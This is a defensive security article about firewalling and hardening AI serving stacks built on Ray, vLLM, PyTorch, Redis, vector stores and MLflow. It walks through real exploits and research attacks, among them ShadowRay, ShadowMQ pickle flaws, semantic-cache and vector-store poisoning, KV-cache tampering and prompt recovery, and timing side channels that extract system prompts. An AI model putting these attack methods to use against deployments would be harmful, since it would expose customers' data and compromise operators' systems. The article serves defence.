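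Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, disputed that this was a vulnerability. Its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that Ray exists to run code remotely. By design, anyone who can send the dashboard a request may already run any program, so a bug that lets the same person run a program gives them nothing new. Anyscale had considered adding a login but feared that users would rely on it and neglect to secure their clusters. It conceded that reasonable people could disagree and promised to add authentication later as an extra layer.

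The first argument is correct about what a job is, but it does not settle whether a login would be useful. It holds only if everyone who can connect is supposed to run jobs. On an open internal network, F and most of its neighbours can connect but are not supposed to run jobs. The second argument is a prediction about how operators would behave. Over the next two years, many operators exposed their clusters even though there was no login to give them false confidence.

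### The ShadowRay attacks

In March 2024 Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks on running programs, reported that attackers were using the missing login (CVE-2023-48022), which it named ShadowRay, to take over Ray clusters on the internet. The attackers mostly installed cryptocurrency miners, but the clusters' job histories showed that the attackers had also copied password hashes. The machines held credentials for production databases, OpenAI, the payment company Stripe and the messaging service Slack. Some also held tokens for the model-sharing site Hugging Face that would have let an attacker replace a company's published models with altered ones.

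MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, dates this campaign from September 2023 to March 2024, so it began before the public disclosure in November 2023. Oligo also found that Anyscale's objection had made the flaw harder for defenders to notice. The public record was labelled "disputed", many scanning tools skip disputed entries, and the OSV database did not list the flaw. OSV has since added an entry, *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), which was last changed in October 2026. It rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10 and still marks it as disputed.

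The size of the first campaign is uncertain. Oligo reported thousands of compromised servers, but Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted 315 affected hosts worldwide the same month. Different units may explain part of the gap, because one cluster with a single public address can contain many machines, and Oligo elsewhere mentions hundreds of compromised clusters. Oligo's estimate that the machines were worth almost a billion dollars is a rough guess, because it relies on the larger count and on Amazon's rental prices.

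Anyscale responded with a script that checks for open ports. The script lists the ports Ray is using on a node and has a server elsewhere try to connect to them. By default, that server is Anyscale's, on the internet, so a clean result doesn't show whether F can connect. Anyscale also published the server's code, so an operator could run it on F's segment to test that path. Anyscale warned that the check can miss ports that a firewall forwards under a different number.

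*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign. The attackers first submitted small test jobs that contacted an address they were watching, which showed them which clusters would run their commands. Further jobs counted the processors. Finally, a job retrieved Ray's list of working nodes and scheduled a copy of the attackers' program on each one. Wiz notes that this spread through the cluster needed no further exploit. Firewall rules between the nodes would probably not have stopped it, because the commands travelled over connections that Ray needs for normal work.

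When a job failed, the attackers used the error messages in the dashboard to correct their programs and try again. They limited their use to about 60% of the processors, apparently to avoid attention. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand nodes, and a server in the campaign had access to a shared drive with 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets.

Lumelsky and Elbaz report over 200,000 exposed Ray servers and acknowledge that some were honeypots, but they don't estimate how many. The apparent growth since 2024 is therefore weak evidence that the number of real deployments has grown. In both campaigns the attackers came in through dashboards open to the internet, not from a front-end model.

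Keeping Ray off the network has not always been enough to protect it. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2025-62593, that let a website send commands to Ray on a visitor's computer. The attack uses DNS rebinding, in which the website's address leads first to the attacker's server and moments later to the local machine. The browser still treats both as the same site and delivers the attacker's requests to Ray. Ray had a check to block requests from browsers, but attackers could bypass it through Firefox and Safari. CISA confirmed in August 2026 that attackers were exploiting the flaw, which Ray 2.52.0 had fixed. The victims are mainly developers, whose computers may hold the credentials for the production cluster.

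### Ray's token and its limits

Ray 2.52.0 also introduced the login that Anyscale had promised two years earlier. An operator gives the cluster a token, which is a long secret string. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) explains that Ray's components reject requests without a valid token, whether they come from a developer or from another part of the cluster. Some connections between programs on the same node are exempt.

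The feature was off unless the operator set an option, although Saglam called it "opt-out", which suggests that it was on from the start. The security company VulnCheck filed this default as a new vulnerability on 26 November 2025. The programme that assigns CVE numbers rejected it within a week because the report "did not identify a valid vulnerability based on the vendor's product security model", according to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database. The decision was about how to classify the default, so a cluster running with it was as open as before.

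According to Ray's guide to token authentication, version 2.59 turns on token authentication by default for clusters that a program starts on its own machine, and version 2.61 does so for every cluster, including those with many nodes. An operator who upgrades an older cluster should therefore check that the setting is on.

The whole cluster shares one token, and anyone who has it can run code on every node. The token never expires. Ray stores it in a file as plain text, and it also crosses the network as plain text unless the operator adds encryption. In the example, a program on O needs the token to submit jobs, so an intruder who takes over that program has it too. An intruder on F does not have it unless the operator copied it there. The token is therefore most useful against a neighbouring machine that can connect to Ray but has no reason to use it. Operators who run Ray 2.55 or later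 on Kubernetes can have Kubernetes check each user's permissions instead, as Ray's guide to Kubernetes authentication explains. Ray's developers still describe tokens as an addition to an isolated network, not a replacement for one.

### Fast connections without checks

Inference engines leave out protection for a different reason, which is speed. A large model may not fit on one machine, so the engine splits each layer's calculation among several machines, which then exchange partial results. A model with 80 layers that needs two exchanges per layer makes 160 exchanges for each token (a word or part of one). At 50 tokens a second, each token takes 20 milliseconds. If encryption added a tenth of a millisecond to every exchange, each token would take 16 milliseconds longer, and the speed would fall to about 28 tokens a second.

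PyTorch's distributed features carry much of this traffic. PyTorch's *Document CI/CD security philosophy*, a revision of the project's security policy, restricts these features to internal communication and warns against using them on untrusted networks. According to vLLM's summary, PyTorch sends messages unencrypted, has no authorisation protocol for performance reasons, and accepts connections from anywhere without checks. Performance is a better reason to leave out encryption than to leave out a login, because encryption adds work to every message, whereas the machines could check a password once, when they open a connection.

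As with Ray, outsiders have reported the consequences as vulnerabilities and been told that the software works as intended. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-259* (2024) describes a way to run code through one of PyTorch's distributed components and notes that several parties dispute the report on those grounds.

Machines use TCPStore, a PyTorch component, to exchange settings and find one another when they start. vLLM let operators specify a private address for one kind of transfer between machines, and its developers expected TCPStore to be reachable only at that address. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* (2026) explains that PyTorch used the address only when connecting as a client, while the listening side accepted connections on every interface.

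Suppose an inference machine has one interface at 10.0.3.20, which G can reach, and another at 10.0.9.20, on a network reserved for the cluster. An operator who chose 10.0.9.20 for vLLM would reasonably believe that G could not reach the service, but the service would also accept connections at 10.0.3.20. Any client that connected could run code, because vLLM rebuilt incoming messages with pickle. OSV rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10, though it affected only one transfer method in vLLM's older V0 engine. PyTorch's developers considered this listening behaviour intentional, so vLLM added its own workaround in version 0.8.5.

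vLLM still warns that PyTorch opens TCPStore on all interfaces by default, even when the whole model runs on a single machine. An operator therefore cannot rely on a configured address alone and needs a firewall rule as well.

Firewall rules for these clusters have to identify machines as well as ports. Earlier versions of vLLM opened a broadcast socket on the primary machine at a random port, so operators could not write a rule for that port in advance. The practical rule was to let the inference machines connect to one another on any port and to block everyone else. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026), the data from that socket is useless to an attacker, because the model's numerical data travelled through PyTorch. The more realistic danger was that a client could slow down or block the primary machine by connecting many times without reading anything.

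Network isolation does not encrypt traffic, so an intruder who can observe the cluster's internal network may be able to read customers' data in transit. Operators who need that data encrypted have to add encryption outside vLLM, for example with encrypted tunnels between the machines.

### An API key that covers some of the paths

vLLM has a login for the requests that applications send it, in the form of an API key. A web server sorts requests by path, the part of an address after the machine's name, and the key protects only paths that begin with /v1, /v2 or /inference. The same server, on the same port, has others that work without any key:

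- /invocations runs the model in the same way as the protected paths, so a caller can simply avoid the key.
- /pause stops the engine from generating answers for anyone.
- /update_weights can replace the model's weights and so change how it behaves.

The last of these has a legitimate use in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a separate program repeatedly sends the engine improved weights. A company that only serves a finished model doesn't need it. An intruder who used it could alter the answers that every customer receives while F, O and G kept working normally. That would take more skill than pausing the engine, because the new weights have to fit the model and the transfer needs some preparation.

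The guide lists /inference/v1/generate among the paths that require a key and, further down, among those that don't require one. An operator can check which is true of a given installation by sending that path a request without a key.

vLLM can also open a second port for gRPC, a protocol that programs use to call one another's functions. This is off by default, and the API key does not cover it. The gRPC port has no login and no encryption, and it listens on the same address as the main server. Anyone who can connect may run the model, pause it, put it to sleep or start a weight update if the operator has configured such updates. If the operator opens G's route to the whole machine instead of a single port, switching on gRPC gives G all of these powers without any change to the firewall.

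An optional vLLM feature can let an attacker into the cluster without a direct connection. It is a demonstration tool that lets the model write Python code and run it in a container. The container uses Docker's ordinary network settings, so the code may be able to contact internal services, including PyTorch's unprotected ports. A customer who persuades the model to write suitable code would be able to run code next to the inference engine instead of only sending text. No firewall rule between F and I would prevent this, because the code runs on I's side. The tool is off by default, and the vLLM project suggests building a more strictly isolated replacement for production.

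To cover the gaps in the API key's protection, vLLM recommends a reverse proxy, a server that receives requests first and forwards only those on an approved list. A firewall that filters by address and port cannot do this, because /pause requests and customers' questions arrive at the same port. The proxy needs to be on I's side of the connection, because an intruder with full control of G could bypass a proxy running there.

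### The same unsafe code in several engines

In 2024 Oligo found that Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models, received messages through ZeroMQ, a library for passing messages between programs. It used a function that rebuilt the object in each message with pickle, a Python module that can run code contained in the data it loads. The connection had no login, so anyone who could send a message could run code on the machine that received it.

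Oligo Security then found nearly identical code in vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, SGLang and Modular's Max Server, all of which run models. It called the pattern ShadowMQ and published its findings in November 2025, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. The code had spread because developers copied files from one project to another. The affected file in SGLang begins with a comment that it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular's developers had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. An operator who switched engines for safety might therefore have installed the same flaw again.

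Meta repaired its code by switching to JSON and Modular by switching to msgpack, formats that carry data without instructions to run. NVIDIA added an HMAC check, in which the sender uses a shared secret to compute a code for each message and the receiver rejects messages whose code doesn't match. NVIDIA's choice shows that an inference engine can check who sent its messages, with overhead the company evidently found acceptable. When Oligo published its findings, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's research system Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable.

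Oligo lists vLLM's case as fixed because the newer V1 engine had replaced V0 as the default, although the maintainers had decided not to repair V0. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026) marks version 0.10.0 as the first unaffected release, so anyone on an earlier version who had chosen to keep V0 for a model spread over several machines remained exposed.

The danger in vLLM was also narrower than Oligo's general description suggests. The unsafe code ran on the secondary machines, which opened connections to the primary machine and read what it sent. An attacker who could only reach a secondary machine could not send it messages through this channel. The attacker had to control the primary machine or redirect traffic on the local network so that the secondary machines read the attacker's messages instead. A firewall around the whole cluster would have kept F in the example from trying either directly,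 but it would not have protected the other machines once an attacker controlled the primary.

Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets on the public internet and used this to show how widespread the risk was. Its search matched the opening bytes of any ZeroMQ connection, and many programs unrelated to AI use the same library, so the count does not measure how many vulnerable inference engines were exposed.

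### Which ports to open, and to whom

The example deployment permits one connection into each of O, G and I. The table also lists the other ports the software may open.

| Service | Port | Who may connect |
|---|---|---|
| O | The port for customers' tasks | F |
| O | Ray's dashboard, Jobs and Client ports | O's own machines, and administrators by a separate route |
| O | Ray's ports for traffic between nodes | O's own machines |
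| G | The port for model requests | O |
| I | The model API, behind a proxy that lists permitted paths | G |
| I | Ports for PyTorch, Ray and transfers between machines | I's own machines |
| I | gRPC | Nobody, unless G needs it |

F should send each customer's task to an ordinary program on O, which accepts a fixed set of tasks and determines what Ray runs. F should never submit Ray jobs itself. If it could, an intruder on F could submit their own program, and the firewall would let it through as permitted traffic. Administrators can reach the dashboard through an SSH tunnel, as the Ray project recommends, without opening port 8265 to the rest of the network. Red Hat builds network restrictions for Ray into its OpenShift AI platform.

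A rule must also specify the destination machine. In Ray's own examples the head node uses port 6379, and so does the cache in the example deployment. A rule that let O connect to port 6379 anywhere on the private network would give O access to the cache, as intended, but also to the head node of any Ray cluster inside I.

O and I should not share a Ray cluster, although sharing one would save machines and simplify scheduling. vLLM's guide treats a Ray cluster as one trust domain, a set of machines with no protection from one another. If O and I shared a cluster, anyone able to submit a job through O could run code beside the model and read its weights. A firewall rule between O and I could not prevent this, because Ray needs that connection. With separate clusters, O has no direct connection to I, and its requests must pass through G.

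Inside I, firewall rules can do much less. Eight inference machines have 56 possible one-way connections (8 × 7), and the engine may need most of them to divide up its work. The useful boundary is therefore around the whole cluster, with G outside it. G's permitted requests still carry some risk, because response times can reveal whether another customer recently sent a similar prompt.

The boundary is also a reason to keep G's keys for outside model providers out of I. Inference workers run the company's own models and never need to log in to another provider, but vLLM can still copy the keys to them. When vLLM uses Ray across several machines, the driver process starts the workers and may copy its environment variables to them so that they have the settings they need. It copies every variable except a few that are specific to each worker and any that the operator has excluded.

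Suppose an operator keeps all the company's settings in one file and loads it on both G and the driver. The driver doesn't use the provider keys, but vLLM copies them to every worker. On Linux, another process running under the same user account may be able to read them. Someone who breaks into a single worker could get the provider keys without touching G. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) reports that intruders who reached real LiteLLM gateways looked for keys like these.

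vLLM's maintainers argue that filtering the variables would not create a real security boundary, because anyone who can use the Ray cluster can already run code on any of its nodes, including the one with the driver. That is true of credentials the driver needs, such as a token for downloading a model. It is no reason to give the driver keys that only G uses. The exclusion list is a weaker remedy than leaving them out, since the operator has to remember to update it whenever someone adds a new key, and vLLM copies any key that is missing from the list.

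## What can an attacker do with a reachable cache?

An attacker who can read a cache may learn what other customers asked, and one who can write to it may change the answers those customers get. AI deployments usually have several kinds of cache. The table below lists four, along with the vector store, which is not a cache but has similar weaknesses.

| Store | What it holds | What reading it reveals | What writing to it changes |
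|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value store, such as Redis | Sessions, job queues, recent results | Customers' conversations and pending tasks | Which customer a session belongs to, which tasks run |
| Semantic cache | Earlier questions and their answers | Other customers' questions and answers | The answers to similar questions |
| Vector store | The company's documents, in pieces | The documents | The passages a model reads before it answers |
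| KV cache | A model's intermediate results for each token | Prompts, after some computation | The model's output for requests that use the altered part |
| Cache files on disk | Compiled model code, tuning settings | Little about customers, in most cases | The code that the inference engine runs |

### Sessions and job queues

Suppose the cache (C) in the example deployment is a Redis server. Redis's developers say it is meant for "trusted clients inside trusted environments" and tell operators to close its port to everyone else. Valkey, an open-source program derived from Redis, has the same trust model. In the example, the orchestrator (O) is the trusted client, and the front-end model (F) has no reason to connect to the cache.

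Since version 3.2.0, Redis has had a safeguard called protected mode, which makes a server with default settings and no password answer only programs on its own machine and return an error to all others. O runs on a different machine, so it gets the error. The operator can fix this by setting a password or by switching protected mode off. With protected mode off and no password, O can connect, but so can every other machine with a route to the port, because Redis cannot distinguish O from F.

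An intruder on F could then read other customers' conversations. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recalls that OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in 2023 after a bug in a caching system showed some users the titles and histories of other people's chats. By writing to C, the intruder could attach their own session to another customer's account or add a task to O's queue. A forged task would bypass the program on O that checks what F sends. The FLUSHALL command deletes everything. The CONFIG command can make Redis save files elsewhere on its machine, and Redis's developers acknowledge that this may let a client run code there.

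An attacker who can write to C can also gain control of O. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, can store the results of individual steps in Redis. According to NVD, versions of LangGraph's checkpoint library before 4.0.0 could load these results with pickle and so run any code in them. An attacker with write access to the cache could add a malicious entry and wait for LangGraph to read it. According to OSV, the code then ran inside the LangGraph process. This caching is off by default. Where it is on, blocking connections from C to O does not prevent this attack, because O fetches the entry over its permitted connection to C.

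### RediShell

In October 2025, Wiz's *RediShell* described a flaw that had been in Redis for about 13 years. Redis accepts small programs written in Lua and runs them in a sandbox meant to keep them away from the rest of the machine. A specially written script could escape the sandbox by making Redis use memory it had already released, and then run any code on the host. Wiz gives the flaw (CVE-2025-49844) the maximum severity score of 10.

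An attacker must be logged in to exploit the flaw, but on a server without a password, anyone who can connect can do so. Wiz found about 330,000 Redis servers on the internet, about 60,000 of them without authentication. It also notes that the official Redis container requires no login by default. InfoQ's *Redis Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability Discovered after 13 Years* reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

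Wiz believes that even more Redis servers are open to internal networks, but it gives no number. InfoQ quotes a similar post by Khawaja Shams, co-founder of the caching company Momento, which says that customers' caches inside private cloud networks often run without authentication. Even with the patch installed, any machine on the network can still connect to such a cache and change its data. Momento has a commercial interest in the subject, but the point follows from how Redis works.

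A password would keep an intruder on F out of C, but not an intruder on O, because O's configuration contains it. The password should be long, because Redis can check many guesses per second. Clients send it to Redis unencrypted unless the operator turns on encryption.

### Stored answers and stored documents

A semantic cache saves the cost of running the model when a customer asks something similar to an earlier question. Like a vector store, it compares texts by meaning. If a stored question is similar enough, the cache returns the answer stored with it. Otherwise the model answers, and the cache stores the new question and answer.

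An intruder who can connect to the cache can replace an answer. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) explains how an ordinary customer may be able to do almost the same by asking questions. The customer takes a common question, such as where to return faulty goods, and adds text that makes the model give a false address. The cache stores the exchange. If the altered question is still close enough in meaning to the common one, the next customer who asks the common question gets the false address. The attacker only needs to be able to send text to the model, and all the traffic uses permitted connections.

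Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Cache Me, Catch You*, tried this on GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, and 75% of their test queries retrieved a poisoned answer. The automated attack in *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) hijacked responses 86% of the time. Both are laboratory results and don't show how often an attacker would succeed against a busy public service. A stricter similarity threshold makes the attack harder but the cache less useful, because fewer legitimate queries match a cached one.

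Giving each customer a separate cache protects the others, but then no customer can reuse answers to another's questions. A company could instead keep one shared cache and store only answers its staff have approved.

The vector store (V) differs in that the model reads the stored text before answering. An intruder who can write to V can plant a passage that O will add to the prompt of every customer whose question retrieves it. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists what an attacker can gain by controlling such passages: taking over the task, extracting other parts of the prompt, corrupting answers and running up costs.

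O needs only read access to V to answer questions, so an operator can give O a read-only credential and reserve the write credential for a separate program that loads documents.

### A model's intermediate results

For each token in a prompt, every layer of a language model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which it uses again when processing later tokens. The inference engine stores them in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. A KV cache is unrelated to key-value stores such as Redis. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts its size at roughly one megabyte per token, so a 2,000-token conversation takes about two gigabytes. Because GPU memory is limited, some systems move parts of the cache to ordinary memory, to disk or to other machines. vLLM sends this data unencrypted, like its other internal traffic.

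The stored numbers can reveal the prompt. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) describes three ways to recover it:

- An attacker who knows the model's weights can calculate backwards from the numbers to the text.
- An attacker with a copy of the model can run likely prompts through it and compare the results with the stolen cache.
- An attacker can add an instruction to repeat the earlier text and let the model continue from the stolen cache.

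Operators should therefore protect a stored KV cache as carefully as the prompts themselves. One proposed defence, KV-Cloak, reversibly scrambles the numbers in the cache. According to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), KV-Cloak's developers report that it reduced the recovered text to the level of random noise, with little loss of speed.

Someone who can alter the cache can influence what the model writes. *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?* (2025) replaced parts of a conversation's cache with parts computed from a different topic, which could steer the conversation towards that topic. Even small changes can matter when several requests share the altered part. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) reports that most single-bit changes to a shared part persisted and altered the output without making it nonsensical. An operator might therefore not notice anything wrong.

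These experiments assume that the attacker can already write to the cache. If the cache stays in GPU memory, that usually means running code on the inference cluster (I). Shi and colleagues used a known flaw to run code in a vLLM server and made it use the first request's KV cache for every other request. Two test users introduced themselves as Alice and Bob, and both received a greeting addressed to Alice. An attacker who can run code on the cluster can do many other things there, so the KV cache adds the most risk when it sits on a separate storage server that machines outside the cluster can reach.

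Wu, Ying and colleagues found a way to tamper with vLLM's cache using ordinary requests. vLLM finds stored parts by their hash, a short code computed from the tokens, and it used a hash function that was not built to resist deliberate collisions. In about 30 minutes on two processor cores, the researchers found text that matched the hash they wanted, and they used it to insert a malicious system prompt. vLLM has since fixed this. It still offers xxHash, a faster function that is not built to resist deliberate collisions either, so SHA-256 is the safer choice for operators whose customers share a cache.

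vLLM also lets callers choose the identifier under which it caches an image. If two callers use the same identifier for different images, the second gets an answer about the first caller's image. O should generate these identifiers itself, at random.

### Compiled code on disk

vLLM saves compiled model code and tuning settings to disk so that it can start faster next time. It loads these files without checking whether anyone has changed them, and some of the formats can run arbitrary code. Anyone who can write to the cache directory may therefore be able to take over the engine. Reading the directory reveals little about customers unless the operator has turned on an optional cache for downloaded images, video and audio.

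An attacker normally needs access to the inference machine to change these files. But an operator may put the directory on a shared drive so that new machines start quickly. In that case, any machine that can write to the drive can run code on the inference machine, even if a firewall blocks all its connections to that machine.

### What response times reveal

An attacker can time a model's answers to learn whether the beginning of a prompt is already in the KV cache, without connecting to the cache. When two prompts begin with the same text, the engine can reuse the stored results for that shared prefix, and the first word of the answer arrives sooner. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) reports a wait of 149.6 milliseconds for a new prefix of 2,119 tokens and 32.8 milliseconds for the same prefix once it was cached.

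A customer can therefore send a guessed prompt, time the answer and learn whether someone else recently sent a prompt that began the same way. The guess uses the same permitted connections as any other prompt, so no firewall rule can block it without also blocking honest customers.

In *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) used such timings to recover prompts one token at a time. They could tell whether a token was in the cache with 99% accuracy, and they recovered system prompts with 89.0% accuracy, using about 111 queries per token. A 100-token prompt would take about 11,000 queries, so limits on each customer's query rate would slow the attack considerably. They assumed a stable network connection for their local tests, and a noisy one would make the timings harder to read. They also timed a semantic cache, where one attempt gave 81.4% accuracy and five gave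 95.4%.

vLLM's guide warns of near-perfect detection with prefixes of only eight tokens, giving a score of 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same score appears in OSV's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching*, which describes a test of an old version of vLLM on a single GPU. The testers had set the cache to match blocks of two tokens. For a one-token prefix the score was 0.571, which is barely better than guessing.

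Recent versions of vLLM match blocks of 16 tokens by default, so an attacker has to guess 16 tokens correctly before the answer speeds up. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>83</sup> possibilities. Addagada points out that this protects free text but not forms. If a bank's assistant builds every prompt from the same template, and the attacker knows everything in it except an eight-digit account number, there are only 100 million possibilities. Checking whether one particular account is in the cache takes a single request.

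The timing difference also depends on the server. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) found that it was harder to detect with small models, short prefixes and fast GPUs, and that it almost disappeared when the server was very busy. A busy server is not always safe, however, because an attacker can use the order of the answers instead of their timing, as Wu, Zhang and colleagues did. The inference engine SGLang can serve waiting requests with the longest stored prefix first. When they knew the template, 60 requests were enough to learn a user's gender, age, weight and height.

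### Secret salts and their cost

vLLM's remedy is a salt, a secret value that it mixes into the hash of a prompt's first block. Each later hash depends on the one before it, so the salt changes them all. Two customers with different salts never share stored blocks, even if their prompts are identical, and the speed of an answer no longer tells one customer anything about the other's prompts.

The salt must be long and random, because an attacker who guesses another customer's salt can still carry out the attack. vLLM therefore advises against using account numbers or user names. The salt is a field in the request, so O or the gateway (G) should set it and discard any value that a customer supplies. OSV lists the timing flaw as fixed in vLLM 0.9.0, but requests without a salt still share stored prefixes with one another, so upgrading alone does not separate customers.

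If each customer has a separate salt, the engine has to process the company's standard instructions again for each one. Yan and Zhang (2026) found in *Mirage* that isolating customers this way increased the median wait for the first token by roughly 45% on a 14-billion-parameter model at moderate load, and several-fold on smaller models under heavier load. Pennas and colleagues isolated only prefixes with suspicious patterns of reuse, which gave up to 70% more reuse and 30% lower latency than isolating every user. Both teams were promoting alternatives to full isolation, and the slowdown in a real deployment depends on how much its customers' prompts have in common.

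Addagada proposes adding the salt after the shared instructions instead of at the start. If 2,000 of 2,119 tokens are the same for everyone, this would keep about 93% of the cache's benefit. With 1,500 shared tokens, the figure falls to 63%. Both figures are calculated, not measured. Currently, vLLM can add a salt only at the start. The operator would also have to keep secrets out of the text before the salt.

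Yan and Zhang keep the cache shared and hide the time difference. Their system counts how many different continuations customers try after a sensitive prefix. Once there are too many, it delays the answers so that they all look as if the prefix were not in the cache. This works against an attacker who needs thousands of guesses, but the answers to the first few guesses are not delayed, so it would do little against someone checking a single account number.

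To protect a semantic cache, the operator has to keep a separate index of questions for each customer or group. A secret salt does not work because the cache matches questions by similarity, which the salt does not change.

### Where to put each store

In the example, only O needs to connect to C and V, so their firewalls should accept connections only from O. The servers that store KV caches and the ports used to transfer them should be inside the boundary around I.

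If G also needs a cache, it should have its own. Sharing C would let an intruder on G add tasks to O's queue or alter customers' sessions, even though none of the twelve permitted connections goes from G to O. Customers who must not affect one another also need separate semantic caches, and separate salts if they share an inference cluster.

Since version 6, Redis has let operators create named users and choose which commands each may run. O's account does not normally need CONFIG or FLUSHALL. To prevent RediShell on an unpatched server, Schaumann (2025) recommends blocking EVAL and EVALSHA, the commands that run Lua scripts, in *redis*, a notice to a security mailing list. Some job-queue software relies on these scripts, so operators should check before blocking the commands.

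On the inference machines, only the account that runs vLLM should be able to read or write vLLM's cache directory. If the operator turns off vLLM's cache for compiled code, Triton, another component, stores its files in a separate directory that needs the same restriction. Operators who distribute compiled files to many machines should create them in a trusted build system and give the inference machines read-only copies.

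## What can an attacker do with reachable logs, traces and dashboards?

A monitoring system collects copies of data from the other services in one place. An attacker who can read those copies may find customers' conversations, company documents and working keys, and one who can change them can hide a break-in. Some monitoring programs also open connections to many machines, so an intruder can use them to reach services they otherwise couldn't.

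### What one request leaves behind

Ordinary monitoring might record that a request arrived at 10:42, took 1.3 seconds and succeeded. AI monitoring often also records the text a language model reads and writes, because the cause of a bad answer is usually there. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a standard set of names for such records, includes fields for the chat history, the system instructions, the model's answer, the retrieved documents, and the arguments and results of tool calls.

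A trace is made up of spans, each of which records one operation. Suppose a customer of the example company complains about a missing parcel, and the operator has turned on all of these fields:

1. The front-end model (F) sends the telemetry collector (T) a span with the customer's message and an identifier for the conversation.
2. The orchestrator (O) sends a span for its search of the vector store, with the query and the documents found. It sends another for a tool that looks up orders, with the customer number as the argument and the name, address and purchase as the result.
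3. The AI gateway (G) sends a span for the call to the model. This contains the company's instructions, the conversation so far, the retrieved passages, the order details and the answer.
4. The inference cluster (I) sends timings and token counts.
5. T holds all this in memory briefly, groups it and passes it to the trace store (S).
6. S writes it to disk, where staff can search it for weeks or months.
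7. The dashboard (D) fetches whatever a member of staff asks to see, using a credential that may open everything in S.

The customer's address is now in S at least twice, in the tool's result and in the prompt. If the span for each model call includes the whole conversation so far, the first message of a ten-turn conversation appears in ten spans, and an operator who has to delete it must find all ten.

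Passwords and keys end up in logs and traces even though no field is meant for them. A tool's arguments may include an access token, an error message may print a program's settings, and customers sometimes paste in passwords.

OpenTelemetry advises developers to leave instructions, inputs and outputs out of traces by default and let operators opt in. Its conventions also recommend recording the address and port of the server that each call went to. Even if the traces omit instructions, inputs and outputs, an intruder who can read them may therefore get a partial map of the private network.

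### DeepSeek's open log database

In January 2025, Wiz examined the internet-facing systems of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and within minutes found a ClickHouse database that anyone could query without a password. ClickHouse is often used to store and search logs. About 30 of DeepSeek's subdomains were visible from the internet, and most looked harmless. The database was reachable on two less common ports, 8123 and 9000.

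One table held more than a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January. They included chat histories and API keys in plain text, the names of internal services, and directory structures. Every visitor had full control over the database's operations, so Wiz could have done more than read the entries. Depending on the configuration, a query might also have returned files from the server's disk, but Wiz did not try this. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it, and Wiz published its findings on 29 January (date inferred from Fortune, 2025). Wiz does not say whether anyone else had found the database first.

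Either a firewall or a password would have kept Wiz out, but a firewall that blocked only internet traffic would not have stopped an intruder already on DeepSeek's private network. In the example, S accepts connections only from T and D.

### MLflow and the forged webhook

MLflow is an open-source platform for developing models and agents, and it can store and display their traces. In the example, it could serve as both S and D. In August 2026, attackers began exploiting an SSRF flaw in MLflow, CVE-2026-64849, to try to steal cloud credentials.

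The flaw was in MLflow's webhooks, which are addresses that MLflow sends messages to when something happens, such as the arrival of a new version of a model. A user can send a test message to a webhook and see the reply. According to MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), the official record of the flaw, MLflow checked the address the user supplied but not any address it was redirected to. An attacker could supply the address of their own server, which would pass the check and then redirect MLflow to an internal service or the cloud's metadata service. MLflow would follow the redirect and return the reply, including any credentials in it. MLflow also looked up the server's IP address again after the check, so the DNS rebinding trick used against Ray would work here too.

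The record rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and lists version 3.15.0 as the fix. It describes the test function as usable without a login. Rapid7 (2026) adds that the flaw began with version 3.3.0 and that an attacker needs valid credentials if the operator has turned on MLflow's login. But the default server does not require a login, as SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* explains.

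Accounts of the attacks rely on the security company watchTowr, which reported exploitation within hours of the flaw receiving its CVE number on 17 August. Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026) dates the first disclosure to 2 August, 15 days before the CVE number was assigned. According to the same article, watchTowr's evidence came from honeypots, so it does not show how many real companies lost credentials. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 19 August.

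MLflow's developers had tried to close this route before. OSV lists an earlier flaw in versions before 3.9.0, which did not check webhook addresses at all, and the check that attackers bypassed in August was added in version 3.10.0. MLflow's built-in AI gateway lacked the same check. Docker's *CVE-2026-71211* describes how the gateway accepted any address from a user, sent requests there and returned the full reply. This required a login, but a read-only account was enough, according to the vulnerability tracker of NixOS, a version of Linux.

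A separate flaw let attackers bypass MLflow's login. CrowdSec, which collects reports of attacks from its users' servers, saw attempts to exploit it from 129 addresses, starting on 20 July 2026.

Firewall rules would limit the damage in the example. An intruder on F cannot connect to S and would first have to take over T. The intruder could then send the forged request over T's permitted connection to S, because MLflow receives traces and webhook tests on the same port. But S doesn't need to open any connections itself, so the operator can block all its outbound traffic, and MLflow's request to an internal service would fail. The metadata service needs separate protection because a cloud machine reaches it through a special local address.

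### Keys and scripts in tracing tools

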